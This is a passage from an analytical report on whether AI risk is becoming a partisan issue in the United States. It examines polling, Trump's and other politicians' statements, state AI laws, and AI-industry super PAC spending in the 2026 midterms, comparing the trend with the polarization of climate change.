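| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison, July) | 85% | 84% | 1 point |
| AI policy should put the public interest first (Fox News, May) | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| There should be more regulation (Navigator Research, October) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| The US should coordinate with other countries (Fox News, May) | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 points |
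| The government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February and March) | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| The risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

An advocate could use this table to argue either that AI is almost nonpartisan or that it is already about as divided as climate change was in the late 1990s. The question about the government's record is especially likely to cause a false alarm, since some Republicans will hear it as criticism of Trump. Even so, 53% of Republicans agreed with it.

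Polls about data centers are also a poor guide, because a growing partisan gap on them may have little to do with AI risk. In July 2026, 53% of Kamala Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, and opposition had grown faster among Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports majorities against local data centers in both parties, with a 15-point gap. In Navigator's 2025 survey, people's main worry about data centers was higher utility bills.

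### Whether opinion follows the presidency

The longest series of polls comes from Pew, which asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2021 and 2023, the share who were mainly concerned was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, according to Tech Brew (2025). By June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties still differed on regulation.

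The 1-point party gap in 2025 is weak evidence of lasting consensus. Republicans had previously been more concerned than Democrats, but their concern fell while Democrats' concern rose. Later polls found Democrats more concerned. In Navigator's October 2026 survey, 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI.

The change may have more to do with who is president than with AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a daily survey about AI, found that Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats in December 2024, the month after Trump's election. It suggests that partisans may support a powerful new technology more when their party holds power in Washington. Pew's figures fit this idea, because Republicans were the more worried party while Biden was president.

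Opinion of AI companies has also become more partisan. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Some of this may be a reaction to the companies' leaders, several of whom have appeared alongside Trump.

If opinion on AI only follows which party holds the presidency, the gap should shrink or reverse when a Democrat next takes office. The climate gap instead widened under Clinton in 1997 and kept widening under George W. Bush. The AI figures so far cover only one change of president, which is not enough to tell the two patterns apart. Even a temporary gap could do harm, because it would make Republicans less willing to support AI legislation while a Republican president has to sign it.

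### Slowing down and staying ahead of China

Many Republicans accept that AI is dangerous but worry that caution would let other countries get ahead. In September 2026, a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were split on whether slowing down, and perhaps falling behind other countries, was acceptable to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead.

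Most Trump voters support some regulation of AI. Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, found that about three in four people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted strict rules or broad principles for AI companies to follow, while only 13% wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. Asked to choose between safety and beating China, Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety.

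Solution aversion may therefore become a problem for AI even though most people now believe in the danger. A Trump voter who hears that reducing AI risk means letting China catch up has a reason to decide the risk is exaggerated. Pollsters could watch for this by checking whether belief in the danger falls first among people who care most about China.

An agreement that also slowed China would remove the conflict, but it is one of the more partisan remedies. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Respondents overall split 51% to 49%. Advocates of a treaty would have to persuade Republicans to accept international cooperation as well as restrictions on AI.

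### Whether views on AI follow ideology

Outside the United States, support for regulating AI doesn't seem to be a specifically left-wing position. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

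People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This was about four times the effect of either of the proposals' other two features. Which proposals people preferred, and whether they wanted AI regulated at all, depended on how risky they thought AI was, not on their left-right ideology.

This differs from climate change, where Pew found that in countries divided on the issue, people on the left were usually more willing to act. It suggests that conservatives don't inherently oppose AI regulation, so if Republicans turn against it, American politics will be a more likely reason than conservative values. But the result about ideology combines all seven countries, including China, and the average could hide a pattern specific to the United States. Ideology also isn't the same as party, and a conservative who likes regulation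 in the abstract might still oppose a Democratic bill.

Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who they expected to gain and lose from AI. Using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, they found that a significant share of the public saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers. These beliefs already aligned with people's political preferences, and they predicted support for policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt.

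Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* explains that the parties already have positions on unions, corporate regulation and free markets, so voters can apply those positions to AI without learning anything new.

People's views on how AI will affect jobs may be separate from their views on regulating it. Someone can expect AI to help workers and still want the government to test the most powerful models. But voters may not keep the two issues apart, which is a danger for AI risk advocates. If people come to associate AI mainly with unemployment, the parties' old disagreement over how to protect workers could determine reactions to any AI bill.

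### Attentive and inattentive voters

If leaders' signals are dividing the public, people who follow politics closely should divide first. Pollsters can check this by comparing the party gap among attentive people with the gap among inattentive people. For example, if 75% of attentive Democrats and 50% of attentive Republicans wanted more regulation, compared with 65% of inattentive Democrats and 60% of inattentive Republicans (these numbers are invented), the party gap would be 25 points among attentive people and 5 points among inattentive people, a difference of 20 points.

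Pollsters rarely publish these figures for AI, partly because ordinary surveys are too small. In a poll with 200 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the final number would be about 14 points. Combining eight such polls would reduce it to about 5 points. Navigator or YouGov could do this if they repeated their questions often enough.

Navigator separates people who actively follow the news from those who come across it passively. In October 2026, 71% of active news consumers and 60% of passive ones had heard negative stories about AI. Active consumers are therefore getting a different picture of AI, but these figures don't show whether the Democrats and Republicans among them are drawing different conclusions from it.

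Politicians are a rough substitute, since they follow politics more closely than almost anyone. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) analyzed surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023. Republican officials were already significantly less supportive of government regulation of AI than Democratic officials. They were also less supportive of several policies, including bias audits for hiring software, rules for AI in parole and sentencing, and requirements that AI systems be safe, robust and fair.

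At that time, Republicans in the general public were more worried about AI than Democrats were. Local officials therefore split along their parties' usual lines on regulation before the public did. Congress likewise split on climate change before voters did, though local officials influence national opinion much less than Congress does. The officials may simply have been expressing a general dislike of regulation rather than responding to any signal about AI.

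The same problem would affect a survey of voters. People who follow politics closely tend to be further apart on most issues, so a wide gap among them on AI doesn't prove that it has become partisan. A better test is whether that gap is growing faster than their gap on other kinds of regulation. Differences in education and income can also distort the results. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs cared less about putting safety before innovation. These people may also follow the news more closely, so pollsters would need to compare attentive and inattentive people of similar backgrounds.

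A narrow partisan gap among people who follow AI closely wouldn't rule out a wider split. In the autumn of 1997, the partisan gap on global warming grew most among people who said they knew little about it.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Issue ownership can speed up a partisan split. Once voters trust one party more on an issue, that party's politicians have a reason to keep raising it, and the other party's politicians have a reason to avoid or attack it. The usual measure of ownership is the share of people who trust Democrats more to handle AI minus the share who trust Republicans more. The share who trust neither party is just as useful, because it measures how many people have yet to take a side.

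Polls from September 2026 conflict. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll that put Republicans ahead by 2 points, within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage" among likely voters. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) then put Democrats 13 points ahead. Earlier polls, including an NBC News poll covered by The Washington Times (2026) and one from Fox News (2026), had shown the parties nearly tied.

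| Who would handle AI better | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, no difference or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, December 2025 | 23% | 25% | 52% |
| NBC News, March 2026 | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, September 2026 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | 32% | 23% | 44% |

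The last column varies mostly because the pollsters offer different choices. Nearly everyone in the Fox News poll picked a party, while NBC News let people say that neither party would do well or that there was little difference between them. When pollsters push people to choose, the answers may reflect general party loyalty rather than opinions about AI.

Timing could explain part of the conflict between the polls. The New York Times and Siena published their results the day after Trump called the danger of AI a hoax, so most of their interviews must have come before the remark. Rasmussen, Quinnipiac and Navigator interviewed people later, and all found a Democratic lead. But the pollsters also used different questions and samples, so the apparent change might not be real.

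Navigator's two surveys provide a somewhat better comparison. Republicans led by 2 points in December 2025 and trailed by 9 in October 2026. But the October report refers to "Trump and Republicans", while the December one refers only to Republicans. If the survey question changed in the same way, naming an unpopular president may have lowered the Republican figure.

Democrats were also gaining on many other issues before the midterm elections, so their lead on AI may only reflect a general preference for the party. In the Quinnipiac poll, their lead on AI was only 2 points larger than their average lead of 11 points on the six other issues. In the New York Times/Siena poll, by contrast, Democrats led on the economy, immigration, the deficit and every other issue except AI.

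In that poll, Republicans led on AI by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 points among men and trailed by 6 among women. If these differences last, each party will hear about AI from a different part of the public, which could push the parties' positions apart even if neither plans it.

Neither party has yet become the one voters trust on AI. In October, 44% of Americans trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. Most voters also thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Disapproval of Trump's approach therefore hasn't given Democrats a reputation for handling AI well.

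But the parties now have more reason to compete for the issue. The share of Americans who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. That is about the same as the share for crime or taxes, but far below the 61% for inflation and the cost of living. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI, so a party that claimed the issue would probably promise more regulation.

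### What Trump has said

Leaders' statements are harder to measure than public opinion. One method is to collect every public statement on AI by members of Congress, governors and presidential candidates, and record whether each treats AI as a serious danger and whether it supports binding rules. A warning sign would be party affiliation becoming a better predictor of these positions. Merkley and Stecula took a similar approach to newspaper coverage of climate change. Nobody seems to have published such a count for AI, so the evidence is still limited to prominent examples.

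In March 2026, Sanders and Schneier wrote that Trump's order against state AI laws had "clarified the ideological alignments around AI". Trump's statements since then have been less clear. In early September, leaders of several AI companies warned of AI's dangers and called for slower progress. On September 14, Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also argued that the United States had to beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). Conservative broadcasters had called climate change a "hoax" nearly twenty years earlier.

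At a summit with technology companies soon afterwards, Trump argued that AI companies should regulate themselves and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". On October 4 he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

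Trump thus moved from denying the danger to accepting some of it while opposing most of the remedies. This matters for AI risk advocates because a Republican who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to discuss how to reduce it, while one who merely dislikes heavy regulation might accept testing or security rules. Afrouzi and Arteaga's experiment suggests that people respond most to unexpected statements from their own party's president, so Trump's November remark about guardrails may have been unusually persuasive to Republicans.

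It is less clear how many people noticed any of this. In October, 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the renaming order, yet Republicans' view of AI had improved sharply since September. Either they heard about the summit in some other way or something else changed their minds. A single dramatic remark can therefore be a false alarm, especially from a president who often changes position. It would be more worrying if other Republicans repeated it.

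### Other politicians

On the other side, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar later made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech (Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

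Most Democratic leaders, including the possible presidential candidates whom Axios asked, have not taken Sanders's position on AI. Rothschild found that Democrats stressed the urgency of the issue without agreeing on what to do. But a voter who heard only Trump in September and Sanders in December could easily conclude that Republicans dismiss the danger and Democrats want a ban.

Republicans are also divided. Politico reported in May that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Republicans in Utah disagreed with Trump about AI regulation. Institute for Family Studies (2026), a brief from a conservative research group, describes several Republican proposals for a federal law that differ significantly. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee named hers the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which may help her propose rules without appearing to oppose the president.

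Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is one of his party's best-known critics of the AI industry. In a survey described in the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, voters agreed more with statements about AI by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies. Trump voters in Republican states were also more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and hold them liable for harm. The institute wants Republicans to reject what it calls AI accelerationism, so it had an interest in this result. The three statements also differed in content, so it is impossible to tell whether voters were responding to the words or the speakers.

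Even a few Republican critics of the AI industry could matter, since Merkley and Stecula's experiment suggests that visible agreement between the parties prevents a backlash. As long as Hawley and DeSantis are visible critics, Republican voters can worry about AI without feeling that they are siding with Democrats. On climate change, that option largely disappeared after primary voters punished Republicans such as Bob Inglis. If Republicans who have criticized the industry stopped, that would be a stronger warning sign than if politicians who never cared about AI became hostile.

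State legislators began with broad agreement. *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, found early support for AI policy in both parties, even for more controversial kinds of regulation. It attributes this partly to the newness of the issue, since legislators had no established party signals to follow and interest groups had not yet settled on sides. The study lists four developments that could end the agreement:

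- the parties define the problem differently
- they prefer different policy tools
- different outside groups become involved on each side
- the issue moves into an area of government where the parties already disagree

The first two have started at the national level. Trump mostly describes AI as a race with China, while Sanders describes it as a threat to humanity and to workers, and they favor opposite policies. The effect of the fourth is harder to predict. By putting the director of national intelligence in charge of the task force, Trump treated AI as a security issue, which may be an easier subject for Republicans than consumer protection or civil rights. This framing could help advocates who want the government to guard powerful models closely, but could also make international cooperation harder.

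### Experiments with party labels

An experiment could show whether party signals are changing people's minds about AI, but polls and speeches can't. Researchers have tested party labels on climate bills, but the AI studies so far have tested something slightly different.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment in which people read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. It tested whether people would excuse such behavior in their own party, and whether reading about it would change their views on regulation. One question was whether governments should immediately stop and forbid the development of powerful AI for the time being. Of 1,477 participants who strongly preferred the Republican Party, 41% said yes. Some of them had just read about politicians misusing AI, which may have raised the figure. Still, it shows that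 a drastic remedy could attract many Republicans in 2024, before Trump returned to office and Sanders proposed a ban.

That study attached the party label to bad behavior, while a poll by Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, attached one to a policy. The group told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were the main supporters of a bill to stop states from regulating AI, then asked what Democratic leaders should do. In response, 71% said leaders should oppose the bill and 14% said they should support it. The poll had no comparison group that read about the bill without learning who supported it, so we can't tell how much of the opposition came from Trump's name.

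A registered experiment called *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* was due to finish on November 1, 2026. Participants say what they expect AI to do to society, and some then reflect on their economic identity before dividing $100 among four organizations. The researchers also ask about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The results should show whether people judge AI differently when thinking about a different part of their identity, but not how they react to a party's endorsement.

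Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by describing a bill that requires safety tests for the most powerful AI models and telling one group that Democrats proposed it and another that Republicans did. A third group would see no party label. In the climate experiment by Van Boven and colleagues, Republicans supported a climate bill 0.74 points less, on a scale from -3 to +3, when told that Democrats rather than Republicans had proposed it. A similar drop for AI testing would mean that the choice of sponsors already matters as much as it did for climate policy in 2014. If the drop were much smaller, advocates would still have time to introduce the idea to voters with sponsors from both parties.

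## Warning signs in campaign money, advocacy groups and legislation on AI

The actions of politicians, donors and advocacy groups can also show whether AI is becoming partisan. Four signs worth tracking appeared at different times in the climate case.

| Sign | When it appeared on climate change | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes split by party | 1990s | Not on the clearest Senate vote, but members differ on data centers |
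| Conservative think tanks adopt a common line | 1992 to 1997 | No, conservative groups disagree |
| Industry money concentrates on one party | From the 1990s | Leans Republican, but goes to both parties |
| Pledges or primary challenges punish dissent | 2009 and 2010 | One large attempt, against a Democrat |

The first two signs would give advocates the most time to respond. The parties in Congress had already been far apart for about a decade when Tea Party voters were unseating Republicans who had supported cap and trade. A wave of primary defeats over AI would therefore probably confirm an existing split.

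The order could be different for AI. Companies have been able to spend unlimited money on elections since the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision. AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to allied political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), although Congress had held very few votes on AI.

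### The Senate vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025, the House passed Trump's main tax and budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws about AI. The ban was an unusually blunt form of preemption because it would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the Senate effort to ban state AI regulation. He changed the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, so that states could regulate AI only if they gave up some of the funds. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a shorter ban with exemptions, then abandoned the deal and proposed deleting the ban. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

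Opposition to the ban crossed party lines. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop it, as had state attorneys general from both parties. But the vote made the agreement look broader than it was, because once the ban was clearly going to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting for it, and Cruz himself voted to delete it.

The party gap can also be measured for votes in Congress. In the Senate, all 47 Democrats and allied independents and 52 of 53 Republicans voted to delete the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill, a gap of 2 points. In the House, 215 of the 217 Republicans who voted yes or no supported the bill containing the ban, and no Democrat did, a gap of 99 points. The House gap is a false alarm, because the bill was mostly about taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in the bill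 when she voted for it. Only votes on AI alone are useful for measuring the party gap on AI, and Congress has held few of them.

A lopsided vote can also give false reassurance, as the Senate's unanimous Byrd-Hagel resolution did shortly before the parties' voters began to divide over climate change. In 2025, senators rejected a ban on state AI laws for different reasons. Some Republicans wanted to protect states' rights or children's safety laws, while many Democrats wanted states to regulate technology companies. That coalition could stop the ban, but it might not agree on a federal law.

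Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and failed. Trump then issued his December order against state AI laws. The campaign group Demand Progress said in a statement in Radio Free's *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026) that by June 2026 Trump and congressional leaders were again pushing for legislation to stop states from enforcing such laws. A recorded vote on such a bill, separate from any budget, would be the best early test of whether Congress is dividing.

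### Who sponsors state laws

Democrats were behind the three strictest state laws on advanced AI. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53, and Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Illinois's SB 315 passed a legislature with large Democratic majorities, and Democratic governors signed all three laws.

California's and New York's laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

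The sponsors' party is weak evidence of a partisan divide by itself, because Democrats control all three legislatures and sponsor nearly every law that passes there. Republican votes are better evidence. New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act 58 to 1 in June 2025. Democrats held 41 seats, so at least 17 Republicans must have voted for it.

Some Republican states have passed or considered AI laws. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, wrote a Texas law that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, though it mostly bans harmful uses of AI and requires little of companies developing advanced models. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill closer to California's law, and the White House told state lawmakers that it opposed the bill. Having only Democratic sponsors for such bills would be more worrying if it happened because pressure from Washington had stopped Republicans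 from proposing them.

Members of Congress already differ by party on data centers. Newsweek scored every member's record from 1 (most skeptical of AI) to 5 (most favorable). Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that the results were mostly mixed within both parties, but that on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Like the League of Conservation Voters' scores, these depend on which actions the scorers count. Even so, they are a first version, for AI, of the measure that showed the climate split most clearly, and they would be more useful if Newsweek repeated them every year with the same method.

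### Data centers on the ballot

Voters have divided less over data centers than politicians have. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, which Trump won in 2024. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, placed limits on data center companies that want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

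Results like these would be hard to get with one party's votes alone. But measures reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the 41 places are not typical of the country. A better test would compare each precinct's support for a measure with its vote for president. If Republican and Democratic precincts in the same town voted about the same way, opposition crosses party lines. If support followed the presidential vote, opposition may not stay bipartisan for long.

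Democratic politicians have a reason to claim the issue for their party. According to the same Semafor report, Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers. In South Carolina, which usually elects Republicans, the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate race in which she called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Graham, who had taken the seat of her late brother Lindsey Graham in July, said in a debate that the country needed to build data centers.

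This campaign may encourage more Democrats to attack data centers and more Republicans to defend them, although some Republicans are becoming less supportive of them. Jon Husted, an Ohio senator who had welcomed data centers as lieutenant governor, sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. He still lost in November. Even a complete partisan split over data centers might not mean that AI risk has become a partisan issue, since opposition to data centers often has little to do with AI risk.

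### Conservative groups that support safeguards

The method McCright and Dunlap used to track conservative think tanks on global warming would also work for AI. Researchers could collect everything that leading conservative think tanks publish on AI and record whether each document accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous and whether it supports binding rules. A sharp rise in the number of documents, combined with a growing share that oppose binding rules, would be a warning sign.

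Conservative groups have so far disagreed publicly about AI regulation. The Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project, a socially conservative campaign group, both opposed the 2025 ban on state AI laws, largely out of concern for children and families. Americans for Prosperity, the group behind the climate pledge, supported the ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, is led by Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative who helped organize Tea Party protests in 2009.

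In July 2026, Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to build support among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

Public First Action's funding is also a problem, because its best-known donor is the AI company Anthropic, which has been in a long dispute with Trump's administration. Conservative groups that care about AI for their own reasons are probably more persuasive to Republicans than groups that could not operate without this funding. It would therefore help to track each group's funding sources as well as its statements.

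Libertarian think tanks oppose most regulation, so their opposition to AI regulation is not a warning sign. The positions of groups that don't oppose regulation in general, such as those focused on family or national security, are a better guide. If these groups began to repeat the industry's arguments, conservatives would be close to a shared position on AI regulation.

### Two networks with an arm for each party

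Most of the AI industry's election money goes through *super PACs*, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million, according to Gage. A news report republished by Representative Lieu's office lists other donors, including the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir.

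Public First launched a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and push for stronger rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to the related nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not pay for election work, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). But a large gift for other purposes can free a nonprofit to spend other donors' money on campaigns, and Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors.

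Both networks support candidates from both parties. Leading the Future pays for Democratic campaigns through a group called Think Big and Republican ones through American Mission. Public First uses Jobs and Democracy, led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and Defending Our Values, led by the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. A tracker from Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's newsletter, gave these totals in July 2026:

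| Spending by July 2026 | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | $7.2 million | $15.6 million |
| For Republicans | $9.3 million | $4.7 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.0 million | none |
| Against Republicans | none | $0.1 million |

Much of the difference between Leading the Future, which looks like a Republican network here, and Public First, which looks like a Democratic one, comes from a single race. In the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, the two networks spent a total of $21.3 million on Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million of that trying to defeat him.

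Public First's share was therefore about $13 million. Outside this race, it had spent more on Republicans than on Democrats, and Leading the Future had spent almost nothing against Democrats. Money in a primary also can't help one party beat the other, so a measure of partisan spending should count primaries separately.

By Rouhandeh's count, groups favorable to the AI industry had spent $18.5 million (63%) on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October. The cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC network was the model for Leading the Future, favored Republicans more heavily. It spent $125.5 million (74%) helping Republicans and $45 million helping Democrats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026).

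The AI industry's tilt toward Republicans could be a false alarm, because companies often give more to the party in power, and Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2026. The next two years will be a better test. If the industry only wants access, it should give more to Democrats after they take over Congress in January 2027. If it keeps favoring Republicans, it has probably chosen a side.

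Figures for AI super PACs such as Leading the Future also leave out donations to groups that support a party's leaders. In 2025, for example, the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, as much as they gave to Leading the Future.

### What the money bought in November 2026

Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all, according to Gage. All three candidates were Republicans: Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Graham's defeat was the most expensive, at $4.8 million.

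The network's other candidates mostly ran in safe seats, so its overall share of winners means little. The crypto network's reported success rate of about 92% was misleading for the same reason. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The Democrats Public First supported won, including Wiener, who will represent San Francisco in the House. Most of the Republicans it supported lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception. In one Florida district, Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Each network's choice in that race could not have been predicted from the candidates' parties alone.

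These defeats are weak evidence that voters punished Republicans for their views on AI. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many Republicans would have lost anyway. But the defeats could still have a partisan effect on Congress. Public First tried to elect supporters of safeguards in both parties and ended up with many more Democrats than Republicans. It will now have to find Republican allies among people it did not help to elect.

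According to Gage, two groups on the other side, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, helps lead Tomorrow Together, and Guardrails Alliance has received money from AI workers and teachers' unions. The two groups opposed ten candidates in the general election, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. Both groups opposed Husted.

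Their success is hard to separate from the Democratic wave, but strategists may not make that distinction. If Democrats conclude that attacking AI companies wins elections, they will do it more often, and voters will learn which party to associate with the issue. Voters probably learned less about this from the super PACs' own advertisements. Most of the ads discussed subjects such as health care and the cost of living and did not mention AI, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*.

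### Whether politicians pay a price for dissent

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's donors hoped to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. A count of politicians who lose a primary after supporting safeguards is more useful if it also records who beat them, because a defeat changes little if the winner also supports safeguards.

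In the main example, the attacks on Bores seemed to help him at first. Piper (2026) wrote in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, the day before the vote, that his support had grown since the attacks began. He then came second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who had campaigned on AI safety. The industry's donors therefore did not replace a supporter of AI rules with an opponent, though they could still tell other politicians that opposing them is dangerous. The race also had other candidates and issues, so nobody can be sure that the money caused Bores's defeat.

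Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the same day's primaries did not silence candidates who wanted AI regulation. In the autumn, Leading the Future became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By November, even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

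In the climate case, the Tea Party could end a Republican's career because many Republican primary voters agreed with it. AI companies have money but no comparable movement, and most Trump voters want some regulation of AI. By July, Leading the Future had spent nothing against Republicans.

Trump is a greater threat to Republican dissenters than the AI industry is. A Republican who criticizes Trump's AI policy could lose his endorsement in a primary even if voters in the district want more regulation. No pledge against AI regulation seems to have spread among Republicans the way Americans for Prosperity's climate pledge did. If one did, it would matter more with Trump's support than with Leading the Future's.

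A single defeat would still be weak evidence because, as with Bob Inglis, a Republican critic of the AI industry could lose for other reasons, such as a scandal or a vote on immigration. Several similar defeats in one year, or a group of Republicans suddenly changing their position before their primaries, would be much stronger evidence.

### The dispute with Anthropic

AI safety could also become partisan because people associate it with one company or group of donors. In October 2025, for example, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated the danger to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company agreed with the administration on many points and that AI should be "a matter of policy over politics".

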